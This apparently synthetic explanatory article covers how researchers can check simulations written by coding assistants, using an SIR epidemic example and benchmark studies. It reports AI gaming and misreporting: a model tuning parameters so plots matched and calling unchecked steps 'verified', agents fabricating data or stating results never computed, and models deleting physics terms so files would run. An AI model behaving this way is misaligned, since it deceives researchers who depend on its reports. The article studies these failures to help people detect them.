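# Using LLM coding assistants for scientific simulation: checking results without reading the code

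## Relying on a simulation whose code you have not read

A computer simulation is a program that imitates how something changes by computing the changes in small steps. Meteorologists and nuclear physicists wrote the first scientific simulations just after the Second World War, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), and economists, engineers, ecologists and epidemiologists have since adopted them. For most of that time, a researcher who wanted a simulation had to program it or find somebody who could. A language model can now write one from a description in ordinary English, often in minutes. The researcher may then run the program and use the result without reading the code.

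Most simulations hold a set of values that describe a system at one moment, apply fixed rules to get the values for the next moment, and repeat. The values at any one step are an intermediate state. The final number is the summary result that people run the simulation to get, such as the load at which a beam gives way or the share of a population that catches a disease. The rules may be equations for the whole system or rules of behaviour for thousands of separate individuals. Scientists call the rules the model in both cases, so "coding assistant" is a clearer name for the language model that writes the code.

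### A small epidemic

As an example, suppose a disease spreads through a population of 1,000 people, one of whom is infected at the start. Everybody belongs to one of three groups. The susceptible (S) can still catch the disease, the infected (I) have it and can pass it on, and the recovered (R) have had it and are immune. Nobody is born, dies, arrives or leaves. Epidemiologists call this the SIR model.

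The simulation depends on two rates. The infection rate is 0.5 a day, which means an infected person infects half a person a day on average while everyone else is still susceptible. Later in the epidemic, some of the people they meet have already had the disease, so the simulation multiplies the rate by the share of the population that is still susceptible. The recovery rate is 0.25 a day, which means a quarter of the infected recover each day and an infection lasts four days on average.

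The program moves forward one day at a time. In words, each day goes like this:

1. New infections are 0.5 times the number of infected, times the susceptible share of the population (S divided by 1,000).
2. New recoveries are 0.25 times the number of infected.
3. The new infections leave S and join I. The new recoveries leave I and join R.

Steps 1 and 2 both use the counts from the start of the day. In symbols, with β (beta) for the infection rate, γ (gamma) for the recovery rate, N for the size of the population and t for the day:

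S(t+1) = S(t) − β · S(t) · I(t) / N

I(t+1) = I(t) + β · S(t) · I(t) / N − γ · I(t)

R(t+1) = R(t) + γ · I(t)

This run uses β = 0.5, γ = 0.25 and N = 1,000, and starts from S(0) = 999, I(0) = 1 and R(0) = 0. The counts will not stay whole numbers, because the rules describe averages rather than individual people. The final number is the share of the 1,000 people who have caught the disease by the time it dies out, calculated as R divided by 1,000 once I is practically zero.

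The one-day step is a choice. Epidemiologists usually write the SIR model as differential equations, in which infection and recovery happen continuously, and the daily rules approximate those equations. A step of h days multiplies the infections and recoveries in each step by h, which is 1 in this example.

All this fits into about a dozen lines of Python, which a colleague who knows the language could read in a few minutes. Real research simulations can run to many thousands of lines, but this one is small enough that a person with a spreadsheet can redo any part of it.

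### What the assistant does, and what the user gets to see

A coding assistant is a language model that writes program code on request. In the simplest arrangement, the user types a description into a chat window, copies out the code and runs it. An agent also runs the code itself and revises it. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, describes a loop in which the agent gathers context, takes action and verifies the results, repeating until the task is complete. For instance, an agent told to fix failing tests might run them, read the error messages, find and edit the files responsible, then run the tests again. The user can interrupt at any point but does not have to.

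Researchers already delegate large pieces of scientific software in this way. Anthropic's *Long-running Claude* explains how to have an agent work on a numerical solver from cosmology, and recommends the method for well-defined jobs that need only occasional human oversight, such as translating old Fortran programs into a modern language.

When the assistant stops, a user who does not read code has a final number, probably a plot, and a few paragraphs explaining what the assistant did and why the result makes sense. All three come from the assistant, which wrote the program that produced the number, chose what to plot, and wrote the explanation.

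An experiment by Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, shows how persuasive such a package can be. *Vibe physics* describes how Schwartz guided Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, through a particle physics calculation using only text prompts, without editing any files. After three days, Claude had produced a twenty-page draft with equations and with plots that matched expectations. When Schwartz read the draft carefully, it became clear that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make plots agree. A later plot showed the predicted curve inside a neat uncertainty band, but Claude had dropped one source of uncertainty as too large and then smoothed the curve. Claude also reported steps as "verified" when it had not checked them.

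The project ended in a sound paper, but Schwartz had chosen a problem that an expert could solve unaided, and went through every step. Someone without that expertise would have seen the same convincing plot and had no obvious reason to doubt it.

Unsupervised agents do not necessarily catch such problems either. *PRBench* (2026), which tests how well agents reproduce published physics papers, describes an electrodynamics task in which the agent's scripts finished without an error but produced no output. Agents in this situation typically accepted what they had as valid, and in the worst cases they made up data.

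The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls a process "epistemically opaque" to a person at a given time if the person does not know everything about the process that bears on whether to believe its result. This kind of opacity depends on the person, so a colleague who knows Python can understand the dozen lines of the epidemic program that are opaque to a user who has never learned it. Humphreys also argues that computer simulations are opaque in a deeper way, because nobody could follow all the relevant steps, whatever their training. If that is right, even people who read code fluently must rely to some extent on a large program's output, and the non-programmer's problem is an extreme case of one that scientists have had for decades.

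### Two ways to be wrong

A simulation can give a wrong result because the program does not do what its rules require, or because the rules describe the world badly. Engineers call the check for the first fault verification and the check for the second validation. According to the magazine Machine Design, the engineering society ASME defines verification with the question "Did we solve the problem/equations correctly?" NASA's standard for models and simulations (2024) defines validation as finding out how accurately a simulation represents the real world for its intended uses. The intended use matters because a rough model may be good enough to compare two vaccination plans but useless for deciding how many hospital beds to order.

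For the epidemic, verification means checking whether the program moves 0.5 · S · I / 1,000 people from S to I each day. Validation means checking whether a real population mixes evenly enough, and recovers steadily enough, for that rule to describe it fairly. A simulation can pass one check and fail the other, because its code may correctly implement rules that fit no known disease or incorrectly implement good ones.

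Specialists further divide verification into code verification and solution verification. Code verification establishes that the program carries out the intended step-by-step procedure, here the three daily rules. Solution verification establishes that the procedure's results are close enough to the true solution of the original equations, here the continuous version of the SIR model. Because a day is a long step, a program's results can still be some way off the solution of the differential equations even if it follows the daily rules exactly.

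The philosopher Eric Winsberg questions whether verification and validation can be separated so neatly. Scientists often choose equations partly because a computer can handle them, and sometimes choose them to cancel out errors in the numerical method. In such cases it is hard to say what it would mean to verify the equations separately from validating them. This objection is fair for climate science or fluid dynamics, but has much less force for a model whose rules fit on half a page. Verification still comes first for a researcher who has not read the code. Until somebody has verified the program, comparing its output with real data cannot show whether an error comes from a bad rule or a bad line of code, and the two errors may even offset each other.

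### Failures that make no noise

Many programming errors are easy to notice because the program stops with an error message or its output is obvious nonsense. In a silent failure, the program runs without error and gives a plausible but wrong result.

A slightly wrong setting can make a simulation's results invalid without crashing it. Molecular dynamics programs, for example, compute the motion of atoms in steps of a few femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second). *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) considers what happens if a user asks for steps of 2 femtoseconds and the assistant sets another value. With 1 femtosecond, the run takes longer but the physics stays valid. With 10, the simulation crashes at once. With 3, it runs to the end but the thermodynamics are wrong. According to the paper, only inspecting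 the script can catch errors like this last one, because they leave no signal in the output. That is true for a user who looks only at the final result, but it is too strong as a general rule, because an overlong time step often makes the total energy drift, and a record of the energy at each step would show the drift.

Such a record, called a trace, is a saved or printed list of the simulation's intermediate states in order. For the epidemic, it would be a table with one row per day and columns for S, I and R.

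*Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows five simulations of diffusion around a cavity that fail silently. Each departs from the request in one respect: the condition at the edge of the cavity, the source term, the diffusivity, the treatment of time or the starting state. All five run, settle on a solution without a warning and produce a smooth, believable picture. About two in five of the paper's 220 test cases ended up running but wrong when the only feedback for repairs was whether the code ran.

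Domain experts may notice that a distorted result looks odd, but beginners are less able to. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026), on assistants that set up simulations combining heat, flow and chemical reactions, describes why this is harder for a newcomer, who has to choose equations, solver settings and boundary conditions all at once. Any of these choices can produce a run without errors but with incorrect physics, and recognising the incorrect physics takes the fluency that the newcomer is still acquiring. Coding assistants expose more beginners to this problem because they remove the technical obstacles that used to stop them before they got a result.

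### No answer to compare with

The natural way to check a program is to compare its output with a reference answer, which is a correct value obtained independently of the program. Software testers call the source of that answer an oracle. The oracle might be a printed table, a pocket calculator, a formula, or an older program that people have good reason to trust. A payroll program is simple to check because an accountant can work out a few salaries by hand and compare them with the program's output.

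This often fails with simulations because people run them to get answers they don't already have. In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called programs "non-testable" if they have no oracle, or if working out the correct output takes too much effort to be practical. One class of these is programs written to find out an answer, which would not have been needed if anyone had known it.

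Scientific simulations tend to belong to that class. Researchers commonly compute step by step because the equations have no solution that can be written as a formula, at least for the conditions of interest. Observations are often no help either, because people simulate what they cannot easily measure, such as next century's climate or an epidemic that has not happened yet. The epidemic model is a mild case, but somebody new to the subject still could not say beforehand whether one infected person among 1,000, at these two rates, leads to a handful of cases or nearly a thousand. Any percentage the program prints will look plausible.

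The argument doesn't need a word as strong as "non-testable", though. Weyuker also observed that a tester can often tell that a result is wrong without knowing the right one. If a program reported 1,300 infections among 1,000 people, and nobody could catch the disease twice, the result would have to be wrong. And even when the researcher has no oracle for the final number, there may be one for an easier question put to the same code.

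### How researchers check in practice

Writing code is one of researchers' most common uses of AI. In a 2024 survey of more than 6,000 researchers at two large German research organisations, 43.2% reported using it for this. Much less was known about what researchers do with the code afterwards. The fullest evidence comes from *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026), which analyses 527 written accounts from a survey of researchers who program. Each respondent described one recent task for which they had used an AI tool, and how they decided whether the output was acceptable. The accounts date from July and August 2025. Nearly all the respondents worked in the United States, most of them at universities, and 40.5% were student research assistants. Six in ten named ChatGPT as their main tool.

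Of the accounts, 506 had enough detail to classify. The table shows the checks that respondents described, and an account could contain more than one.

| Check described | Accounts | Share of 506 |
|---|---|---|
| Running the code | 267 | 52.8% |
| Inspecting the output | 114 | 22.5% |
| Reading the code | 98 | 19.4% |
| Looking at a plot | 82 | 16.2% |
| Domain knowledge or intuition | 56 | 11.1% |
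| Consulting documentation, published work or reference code | 45 | 8.9% |
| Comparing with an earlier or known result | 38 | 7.5% |
| Automated tests | 14 | 2.8% |
| Asking the assistant to explain | 14 | 2.8% |
| Review by another person | 10 | 2.0% |
| Working the mathematics by hand | 6 | 1.2% |
| Asking a second AI tool | 2 | 0.4% |

Running the code was by far the most common check, but a silent failure passes it by definition. Fewer than one in five accounts mentioned reading the code. The figure for automated tests is low partly because the researchers counted phrases like "I tested it" as running the code unless the respondent clearly meant a set of prepared tests. Respondents may also have done more than they wrote down, so the figures are lower bounds. Still, 28.7% of the same respondents said elsewhere in the survey that they regularly use unit tests (small automated tests of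 separate parts of a program), about ten times the share who mentioned tests of any kind when describing how they judged the AI's work.

People with tasks close to simulation checked their results rather better than average. In the 59 accounts of mathematical or scientific computing, just 7 respondents relied only on running the code, and 34 combined several checks. Some compared the output with textbook examples or published results. One asked for a function with heavy mathematics "that I didn't fully understand, and didn't need to fully understand", and tested only its behaviour, using inputs for which they knew what to expect.

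The respondents also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in doing the task without AI, in the tool's ability to do it, and in their own ability to evaluate the output. O'Brien and colleagues found no reliable sign that people who checked more felt surer of their evaluation. The number of different checks a respondent described was almost unrelated to their confidence in evaluating the output (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), and which of the five most common checks they had used did not help predict that confidence. It did correlate with confidence in the tool (0.33) and with confidence in doing the task without AI (0.30).

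There are two possible explanations for this. Short free-text answers are a crude measure of what people did, so they could hide a real link between checking and confidence. Alternatively, trust in the tool may partly take the place of checking. The survey cannot show which explanation is right. It is unlikely that the result arose because some people ticked high numbers on every question, since confidence in the tool and confidence in oneself were unrelated (0.02). Under either explanation, a researcher's feeling of having checked a result well is poor evidence that the researcher did.

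Respondents with more programming experience were more confident that they could do the task alone and more confident in their evaluations, but confidence in the tool was about the same at every level of experience. Those with less than roughly four years of programming therefore rated the tool above themselves, while those with more rated it below. Yet beginners and experienced programmers described much the same checks, and about as many of them, so the people with the least experience to fall back on if the tool was wrong did not report checking more thoroughly. The finding about confidence in the tool needs some caution, because people who distrusted an assistant for a given task would probably not have used it and so would have had no episode to describe.

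Most of these respondents were not yet using agents, which can write and run their own tests, and O'Brien and colleagues say their data are already out of date. Their distinction between two kinds of check still applies to agents. Running the code, looking at the output and asking the assistant to explain itself involve only the person and the tool. A hand calculation, a reference program or a colleague adds evidence that depends less, or not at all, on whatever produced the code. In the 2025 accounts, checks of this second kind were mostly in the lower half of the table.

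## What a final number can tell you about the program behind it

Inspecting the output was the second most common check in the 2025 survey. For a simulation, this often means judging whether the final number seems right. The small epidemic is a good test of how much this check can establish, because anyone with a calculator can work out its final number without the program.

At these rates an infected person passes the disease to two others on average while everyone is still susceptible (half a person a day for four days). Let z be the share of the population that catches the disease. *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* gives a short argument for what z must be. If 1,000z people each pass on the disease twice, there are 2,000z transmissions, or 2z for every member of the population. Some of these reach people who have already had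 the disease and do nothing. If the transmissions fall at random, the chance that a given person receives none is exp(−2z), and the people who receive none are the ones who escape. So

1 − z = exp(−2z)

You can solve z = 1 − exp(−2z) by starting with z = 1, calculating the right-hand side, using the result as the new z, and repeating. The values run 0.865, 0.823, 0.807, 0.801 and settle at about 0.797. In the continuous version of the model, 79.7% of the population catches the disease.

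### Three programs and one answer

Suppose three researchers ask a coding assistant for this simulation and get three different programs.

The correct program follows the daily rules exactly and prints about 81%. This is higher than the continuous version's 79.7% because the program updates only once a day. Under the daily rule, when 160 people are infected, 8% of susceptible people catch the disease that day (0.5 × 160 / 1,000). In the continuous version, the same risk acts from moment to moment on a shrinking group, so only 7.7% catch it. The small excess builds up over the weeks around the peak.

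The leaking program has the right rules but updates S too early. It subtracts the new infections from S, then uses the reduced S to calculate how many people to add to I. On a day that starts with 500 susceptible and 140 infected, 35 people leave S, which falls to 465, but only 32.55 are added to I. The other 2.45 are no longer in any group. Over the whole epidemic the program loses about 40 people this way, yet it prints about 78%.

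That figure depends on how the program calculates the share. The leaking program uses (1,000 − S) / 1,000, which counts everyone who is no longer susceptible. In a correct program this equals R / 1,000 once nobody is infected, so either formula is reasonable. In the leaking program, R / 1,000 would give about 74%, because the lost people never reach R. A trace would show the leak directly, because the total of S, I and R would shrink from day to day.

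The slow program has both rates halved, to 0.25 and 0.125 a day. An assistant could easily produce it by scaling the rates for half-day steps and then counting each step as a day. It prints about 80%, the closest of the three, but its epidemic takes twice as long as it should.

| Program | Share infected | People lost | Time to the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | about 81% | none | about 4 weeks |
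| Leaking | about 78% | about 40 | about 4 weeks |
| Slow | about 80% | none | about 8 weeks |

The percentages and the number of lost people are first-order estimates. They include only the leading effect of the long step and of each defect on the exact solution, so a real run will differ slightly.

A researcher who knew the exact answer and picked the program with the closest result would pick the slow one. Changing the tolerance does not help, because all three programs are within two points of 79.7% and only the slow one is within one point. Somebody using the slow program to plan hospital staffing would expect about 22 new infections on the worst day, when the correct program gives about 45.

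### Why wrong programs can agree with right ones

One reason is that a summary discards most of the simulation's output. A hundred days of the epidemic produce 300 values of S, I and R, but the final number is a single percentage. *Optimal but unequitable prophylactic distribution of vaccine* shows the same loss for one person. It calculates the chance of escaping infection from the total risk over the whole epidemic, regardless of when that risk occurred.

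A program's internal state can go wrong while its output stays correct, which software testers call failed error propagation. *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a faulty line triples a number when it should add 2, and a later line keeps only the remainder after division by 4. If the input is 5, the faulty line gives 15 instead of 7, but both leave a remainder of 3, so the output is correct. If the input is 4, the faulty line gives 12 instead of 6, the remainder is 0 instead of 2, and the output is wrong.

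The more a program compresses its state, the more often a wrong internal state should still lead to a correct output. Clark and Hierons (2011) defined a measure of lost information, called Squeeziness, and found that it correlated strongly with the likelihood that different states end in the same output. Androutsopoulos, Clark and colleagues (2014), in *An analysis of the relationship between conditional entropy and failed error propagation*, ran 7.14 million test cases on 30 programs. On average, one test in ten had a wrong internal state and a correct output. Two of their five measures of information loss correlated at nearly 0.95 with how often this happened.

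Jahangirova and colleagues tested whether real bugs behave this way too. They took 386 bugs from six open-source Java projects and compared the internal states of the faulty versions with those of the versions programmers later fixed. In 258,372 runs of single methods (small units of a program), every wrong state they found reached the output. When they ran a whole program, a tool that shortens JavaScript files, 60 of 528 runs (11.4%) produced the right final output despite a wrong internal state. All 60 came from four bugs, so the percentage is rough, but the researchers conclude that people who test whole systems should check intermediate results as well.

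The one-in-ten miss rate comes from experimenters who could compare an entire output file with the fixed program's output, a perfect reference. A researcher who has one percentage and nothing to compare it with will probably miss far more.

Errors can also cancel. In the leaking program, the long time step raises the share infected by about 1.4 points. Losing people who would have infected others lowers it by about 2.8, so the program ends up roughly as far below the exact answer as the correct program is above it. Step errors can be much larger. Buonomo, Messina and colleagues (2026), in *EPITIME*, tested a correct solver for a more general epidemic model on a population of 100,000. The exact share infected was 81.6%, but with time steps of 0.1 the solver gave 76.8%. A bug that raised the share by five points would have brought that result closer to the exact answer.

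The slow program's defect goes undetected for a simpler reason, which is that the final share does not depend on speed. *The impact of spatial and social structure on an SIR epidemic* derives the final share from a quantity that stays constant throughout the epidemic, S · exp(βR / γN). The two rates appear in it only as the ratio β/γ, so any pair with a ratio of 2 gives the same exact answer. A second summary number may not help either. *Epidemic interventions* derives the largest number of people infected at once in a similar way, also without using time. In the continuous version of this epidemic, that peak is about 153 people with the original rates or with both rates halved.

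A correct final size also doesn't rule out errors in parts of a model that don't affect the spread of the disease. The epidemic model in *Dynamic properties of Kermack-McKendrick-like models* includes hospital wards and intensive care, but the hospital and intensive-care rates do not appear in its formula for the final size. A program could send ten times too many patients to intensive care and still print the right share infected.

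A case similar to the slow program has occurred in practice. In *False Summit and Silent Drift*, an assistant wrote a simulation of graphene growing on copper foil, in which the film should eventually cover 95.0% of the surface. One version reached 98.5%, which is not alarming on its own, but it got there in half a second, about 200 times too fast, because the assistant had inverted a gas-density formula. The simulation still converged, the coverage stayed between 0 and 100%, and the mass balance was almost perfect.

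The number may not have come from the program, because a language model can write code and then state a result without running it. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) ran the models' code and compared the output with the results the models had stated. One invented result was wrong by eleven orders of magnitude. In another case, the stated result matched the answer key but not the output of the model's code, so a grader who saw only the answer would have marked it correct.

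### How much a passed check is worth

A little arithmetic shows why some checks deserve more weight than others. Suppose a researcher thinks, before seeing any output, that the program is correct with probability p. Correct programs always pass a certain check, and wrong ones pass it with probability q. If the program passes, the researcher should now believe that it is correct with probability

p / (p + (1 − p) · q)

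Bayes' rule is easier to follow with counts than with probabilities. Suppose 60 of 100 programs are correct (p = 0.6), and the first check is whether the final number looks plausible. Suppose also that every correct program passes this check, as do 80% of the wrong ones (q = 0.8). Then 60 correct programs and 32 wrong ones pass. Of those 92, 60 are correct, so a pass raises the researcher's confidence in a program from 60% to 65%.

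If only 5% of wrong programs pass the test (q = 0.05), 2 wrong programs pass along with the 60 correct ones, and the chance that a passing program is correct rises to 97%.

These values of q are illustrations, and nobody has measured q for "looks plausible" in general. The value of q also depends on the kind of error. Comparing the epidemic's final share with 79.7% is a good way to catch a mistyped recovery rate, but q is 1 for the halved rates, so passing should not change the researcher's mind at all.

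Several weak checks don't easily add up to a strong one either. Three independent checks with q = 0.8 would together let through about half of the wrong programs, raising confidence from 60% to 75%. Looking at the number, the plot and the assistant's explanation raises confidence by less than that, because an error that leaves one of them plausible tends to leave the others plausible too.

The formula also assumes that correct programs always pass. That assumption is false with a one-point tolerance around 79.7%, because the correct program's one-day steps put its result outside that range.

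### Checking the equations instead of the output

MooseBench, a benchmark that Song and colleagues published in May 2026 with their study of silent failures, provides the best available figures on how likely an AI-written simulation is to be right if it runs. MOOSE is an open-source program that solves equations for heat, flow, stress and similar processes. Its users describe a problem in an input file, which lists the equation terms by name, along with the boundary conditions, material values and treatment of time. If an assistant is asked to simulate a steel rod warming up and leaves out the term for change over time, MOOSE calculates the final steady temperature instead and gives no error.

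MooseBench has 220 requests, written in engineering language without MOOSE vocabulary. Nearly half concern heat conduction, and the rest cover elasticity, plasticity, flow through porous materials and the evolution of material phases. Each request includes everything needed to determine the equations and comes with a correct input file written by an expert.

Every named term in a MOOSE file stands for a known piece of mathematics, so an ordinary program can turn the file back into equations. The program looks up each term in a table and records which variable the term acts on, what kind of operation it is (diffusion, for instance, or change over time) and its coefficient. It then adds the boundary conditions, starting values and material values, and notes whether the problem changes over time. Terms missing from the table go on a separate list and do not count towards the score, but the table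 covers 762 of the 766 terms in the experts' files. This step uses no language model and does not require running the simulation.

The program then compares the reconstructed equations with the expert's. The result is an Intent Fidelity Score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 − (weight of the items that fail) / (weight of all items)

A missing time term has a weight of 4, because it changes the type of equation. A wrong main operation has a weight of 3, a wrong type of boundary condition 2, and a wrong value 1. In a simplified example, a request has one time term, one diffusion term and two boundary conditions, for a total weight of 4 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 11. A file that omits only the time term scores 1 − 4/11, or 0.64. In the experiment, a file counted as having the right equations if it scored at least 0.85.

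Song and colleagues compared two ways of helping a model repair its files. In one, the model received the errors from running the file and a general instruction to fix any problems. In the other, it received a list of the mismatches between its file and the intended equations. In both, the same supporting software filled in defaults and fixed mechanical slips. The table gives shares of all 220 cases.

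| Model | Feedback | Ran | Ran, right equations | Ran, wrong equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Running only | 83.2% | 43.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Equations | 91.4% | 60.0% | 31.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Running only | 82.3% | 42.3% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Equations | 86.8% | 56.8% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Running only | 74.1% | 35.0% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Equations | 87.7% | 60.0% | 27.7% |

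When the only feedback came from running the simulation, about half of the files that ran solved the wrong physics (39–40% of all cases). So 0.5 is a sensible starting value of p for somebody who knows only that the simulation ran. From there, a plausible-looking result (q = 0.8) raises confidence to 56%, whereas passing a sharp test (q = 0.05) raises it to 95%.

Feedback about the equations raised the share of input files that ran with the right equations by 14 to 25 percentage points. The feedback compares the input file with a list of equations that the language model draws up from the request, because outside a benchmark there is no expert's file to compare it with. The researchers used the experts' files only for the final scoring. But if the model misreads the request, the feedback will push the file towards the wrong equations.

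Repairing a file until it runs can also make it worse, because the easiest way to remove an error message is often to delete whatever caused it. One elasticity file scored 0.61 but referred to a material property that the model had never defined. In response, the model removed the stress terms, and the score fell to 0. In another case, the task was to simulate heat and carbon spreading through a two-dimensional piece of steel, and the researchers told a model to produce something that MOOSE would accept, even if it had to simplify. The model wrote a one-dimensional simulation of temperature alone, which ran.

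The score does not cover mesh quality, the error from finite steps, or agreement with measurements. A file counts as "ran" if MOOSE started solving before the first error, or showed no error within two seconds, so some of these simulations might have failed later.

Wrong numbers inside correct equations are a bigger gap. In one example, an assistant set a thermal conductivity to 0.3 instead of 3, so heat spread ten times too slowly, but the plots looked normal, much as in the slow epidemic. Of 766 imperfect files that models wrote without feedback, 12.5% had only errors of this kind, and these scored 0.94 on average. Equation feedback does not seem to help with these errors. All three models in the table scored lower on coefficients with equation feedback than with repair guided only by running the file. So some of the files counted as right in the table would still give wrong results.

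The method also relies on input files that list their terms by name. Song and colleagues got it to work on small sets of examples in four other simulation languages, but an ordinary Python program like the epidemic simulation has no such list.

The models in this experiment are from early 2026, and newer ones have similar problems. *ScienceIDE* (2026) examines how Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's Astra failed on 85 difficult tasks from scientific codebases. In one task, both models' code ran but left out a rule for when to keep the previous time step.

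### When the final number is enough to reject a program

A final number can give much stronger evidence that a program is wrong than that it is right. If correct programs always pass a check, a single failure proves the program wrong, however confident the researcher was beforehand. The check requires only an estimate or a limit that does not come from the program.

For the epidemic, the equation for z gives an expected result of 79.7%, and some mistakes in the program would produce a very different number. If the assistant types a recovery rate of 0.025 instead of 0.25, infections last forty days, each infected person infects twenty others at the start, and the program prints almost exactly 100%. If it swaps the transmission and recovery rates, the outbreak dies out after about two cases and the program prints 0.2%.

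You can find a lower limit for the result without the equation. The number of infected people grows as long as more than half the population is susceptible, because while that is true each infected person infects more than one other. Half the population has caught the disease by the time the number of infected people starts to fall, so any program that prints a total below 50% for these rates must be wrong.

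Such an estimate could have saved a lot of trouble in the graphene project. Early on, the assistant wrongly set the speed of the gas entering the reactor to 14.6 metres per second. The check at that stage covered only the shape of the flow, which was fine, and the error remained through thirteen more prompts. A few lines of arithmetic give the right value. The reactor receives 100.5 cubic centimetres of gas per minute, measured at normal pressure and 0 °C. At the inlet's low pressure and room temperature, the gas takes up about 1,040 times as much space, so the flow is roughly 1,750 cubic centimetres per second. Dividing by the tube's cross-section of 5.07 square centimetres gives a speed of 3.45 metres per second.

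The assistant's value was about four times too high, and even a rough estimate would have revealed the error. The leaking epidemic program's result is less than two percentage points from the exact answer, so an estimate would have to be more precise than the correct program's result to reveal the leak.

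## Decisions to make before the code is written

A rough estimate is most useful if the researcher makes it before seeing any output, because it is easy to find reasons why a number already on the screen should be right. A researcher who is not going to read the code should therefore settle several things before asking for any: what the assistant will write, exactly what the simulation should do, a few values worked out by hand, and the pass marks, which are numerical criteria the output must meet. The researcher should then ask for the code one piece of physics at a time.

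### A new program or an established solver

An assistant can write the whole simulation, as in the epidemic example, or only an input file for an established solver such as MOOSE. The solver's numerical method has usually had years of testing, so the researcher mainly has to check the input file's description of the problem. MooseBench showed how often that description is wrong, but a file of named terms is still easier to check than thousands of lines of new code.

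Zhou, Qian and Leung (2026), in *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?*, measured what happens when the language model does not write the difficult code. Their tasks involved analysing the output of an Earth system model, a large simulation of climate, land and rivers, but not running it. In their framework, ESFlow, the language model chooses from 24 expert-maintained tools and specifies how each one's output feeds into the next. An ordinary program checks this list of steps and runs it. For comparison, the same language models also wrote their own Python scripts for the same tasks. Six language models attempted each of the seven tasks four times, for a total of 168 runs per method.

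| Outcome | ESFlow | ESFlow after repair | Own script | Own script after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 137 | 143 | 9 | 15 |
| Plausible but wrong | 8 | 8 | 27 | 66 |
| Visibly wrong | 0 | 3 | 21 | 37 |
| Crashed or incomplete | 23 | 14 | 111 | 50 |

A run counted as correct if its numbers were identical to those from a workflow that the researchers had built by hand and inspected. If a run crashed, the model received the error message and could try again, up to three times. These retries stopped 61 scripts from crashing, but 39 of them then gave plausible wrong numbers. Even without repair, one GPT-5 script counted the sea in coastal grid cells as land and still came within 1–2% of the correct averages for six river basins.

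ESFlow does not check whether the model uses the tools sensibly. All eight of its silent failures came from one small model, o4-mini, which ran correct tools with the wrong settings. For instance, when asked about 1985–1989, it analysed only 1985 and 1989. The researcher still has to know which analysis answers the question.

There are reasons to be cautious about the size of the gap between 137 and 9. In the journal's public review of *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?*, an anonymous referee asked how the researchers had validated their tools. If the reference results came from the same tools, an error in a tool would affect both sides of the comparison and go unnoticed. The referee also asked whether the models writing scripts could call those tools. The prompts told those models to write standalone scripts, so the gap partly reflects the advantage of having most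 of the work already done, which still matters to someone choosing how to work.

Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026), in *Reliability by Architecture*, divided the work in a similar way for running simulations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote input files for GEOS, an open-source solver for flow and stress underground, making ten attempts in each set-up at each of two problems about storing carbon dioxide in rock. When the model had only the request, 5 of 20 files had a structure GEOS accepts. Adding documentation, working examples and fixed instructions raised this to 20 of 20, but none of those files produced a result that passed the researchers' checks. Fixed rules for tidying up the files did not help on their own, because the starting state or the well pressures were still wrong. All 20 attempts passed once ordinary code also calculated those values from the request.

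An expert has to write such rules for each kind of problem. Taverniers and colleagues had used these same two problems while developing theirs, so the result is weak evidence about unfamiliar problems. Their tests also show that a solver and a set of physics checks can miss serious errors. One request was to inject 2 kilograms of carbon dioxide a second for 1,460 days, then monitor without injection. Early versions injected 5 or 10 kilograms a second and did not stop, but they passed the mass conservation check because the amount stored matched the amount injected. In another test, the researchers deliberately made the sealing rock above the store as permeable as the store, and the simulation still passed every physics check. Both errors are easy to find by comparing the input file with the request.

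*Reliability by Architecture* and *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages* (2026) both find that errors in how the parts fit together are harder to catch than errors in the parts. In the second paper, automatic checks on input files for LAMMPS, a molecular dynamics solver, caught faulty commands well, but a person still had to find inconsistencies between steps that depend on one another.

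A solver's default settings can also determine parts of a simulation that nobody has thought about. Lie, Møyner and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Scientific Simulation*, had an agent simulate water pushing oil through an underground reservoir, and told it to state all its assumptions. The agent never stated that the fluids were compressible, because that was the solver's default and not something the agent had chosen. A second agent then rebuilt the simulation from a technical report on the first. The report did not mention compressibility, so the second agent made the fluids incompressible. Both simulations ran properly, but the water spread in a patchy, mixed pattern in the original, while in the rebuilt one it sank and ran along the bottom layer. A researcher using a solver should ask for a list of every setting left at its default and check it against the manual.

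An established solver is usually the better choice for heat, flow or mechanics, because a sound numerical method is hard to write and hard to check without reading the code. For the epidemic, a solver would save about a dozen lines of Python, but the user would have to look up its defaults.

### One page that describes the simulation

Assistants do not reliably notice that a request is incomplete. In *SCICONVBENCH*, Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues (2026) took well-defined problems from computational science and removed information or added contradictions. The model could ask a simulated user one question at a time before writing out the full task. Models handled contradictions fairly well, but the best model resolved only 52.7% of the fluid mechanics cases with missing information. Models also often filled gaps with assumptions they never mentioned to the user.

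The benchmark divides a complete request into nine parts, which also make a good outline for a specification. This is what they could look like for the epidemic:

| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Find the share of people who catch the disease, and the size and day of the peak |
| Space or population | One group of 1,000 people who mix evenly |
| Rules | The three daily rules, with infections and recoveries both calculated from the counts at the start of the day |
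| Properties | Infection rate 0.5 per day, recovery rate 0.25 per day |
| Boundaries | Nobody is born, dies, arrives or leaves |
| Starting values | On day 0, S = 999, I = 1 and R = 0 |
| Numerical settings | Steps of one day, no rounding to whole people, stop when I is below 0.01 |
| Outputs | R / 1,000 at the end, and S, I and R for every day |
| Software | Python, without a ready-made epidemic package |

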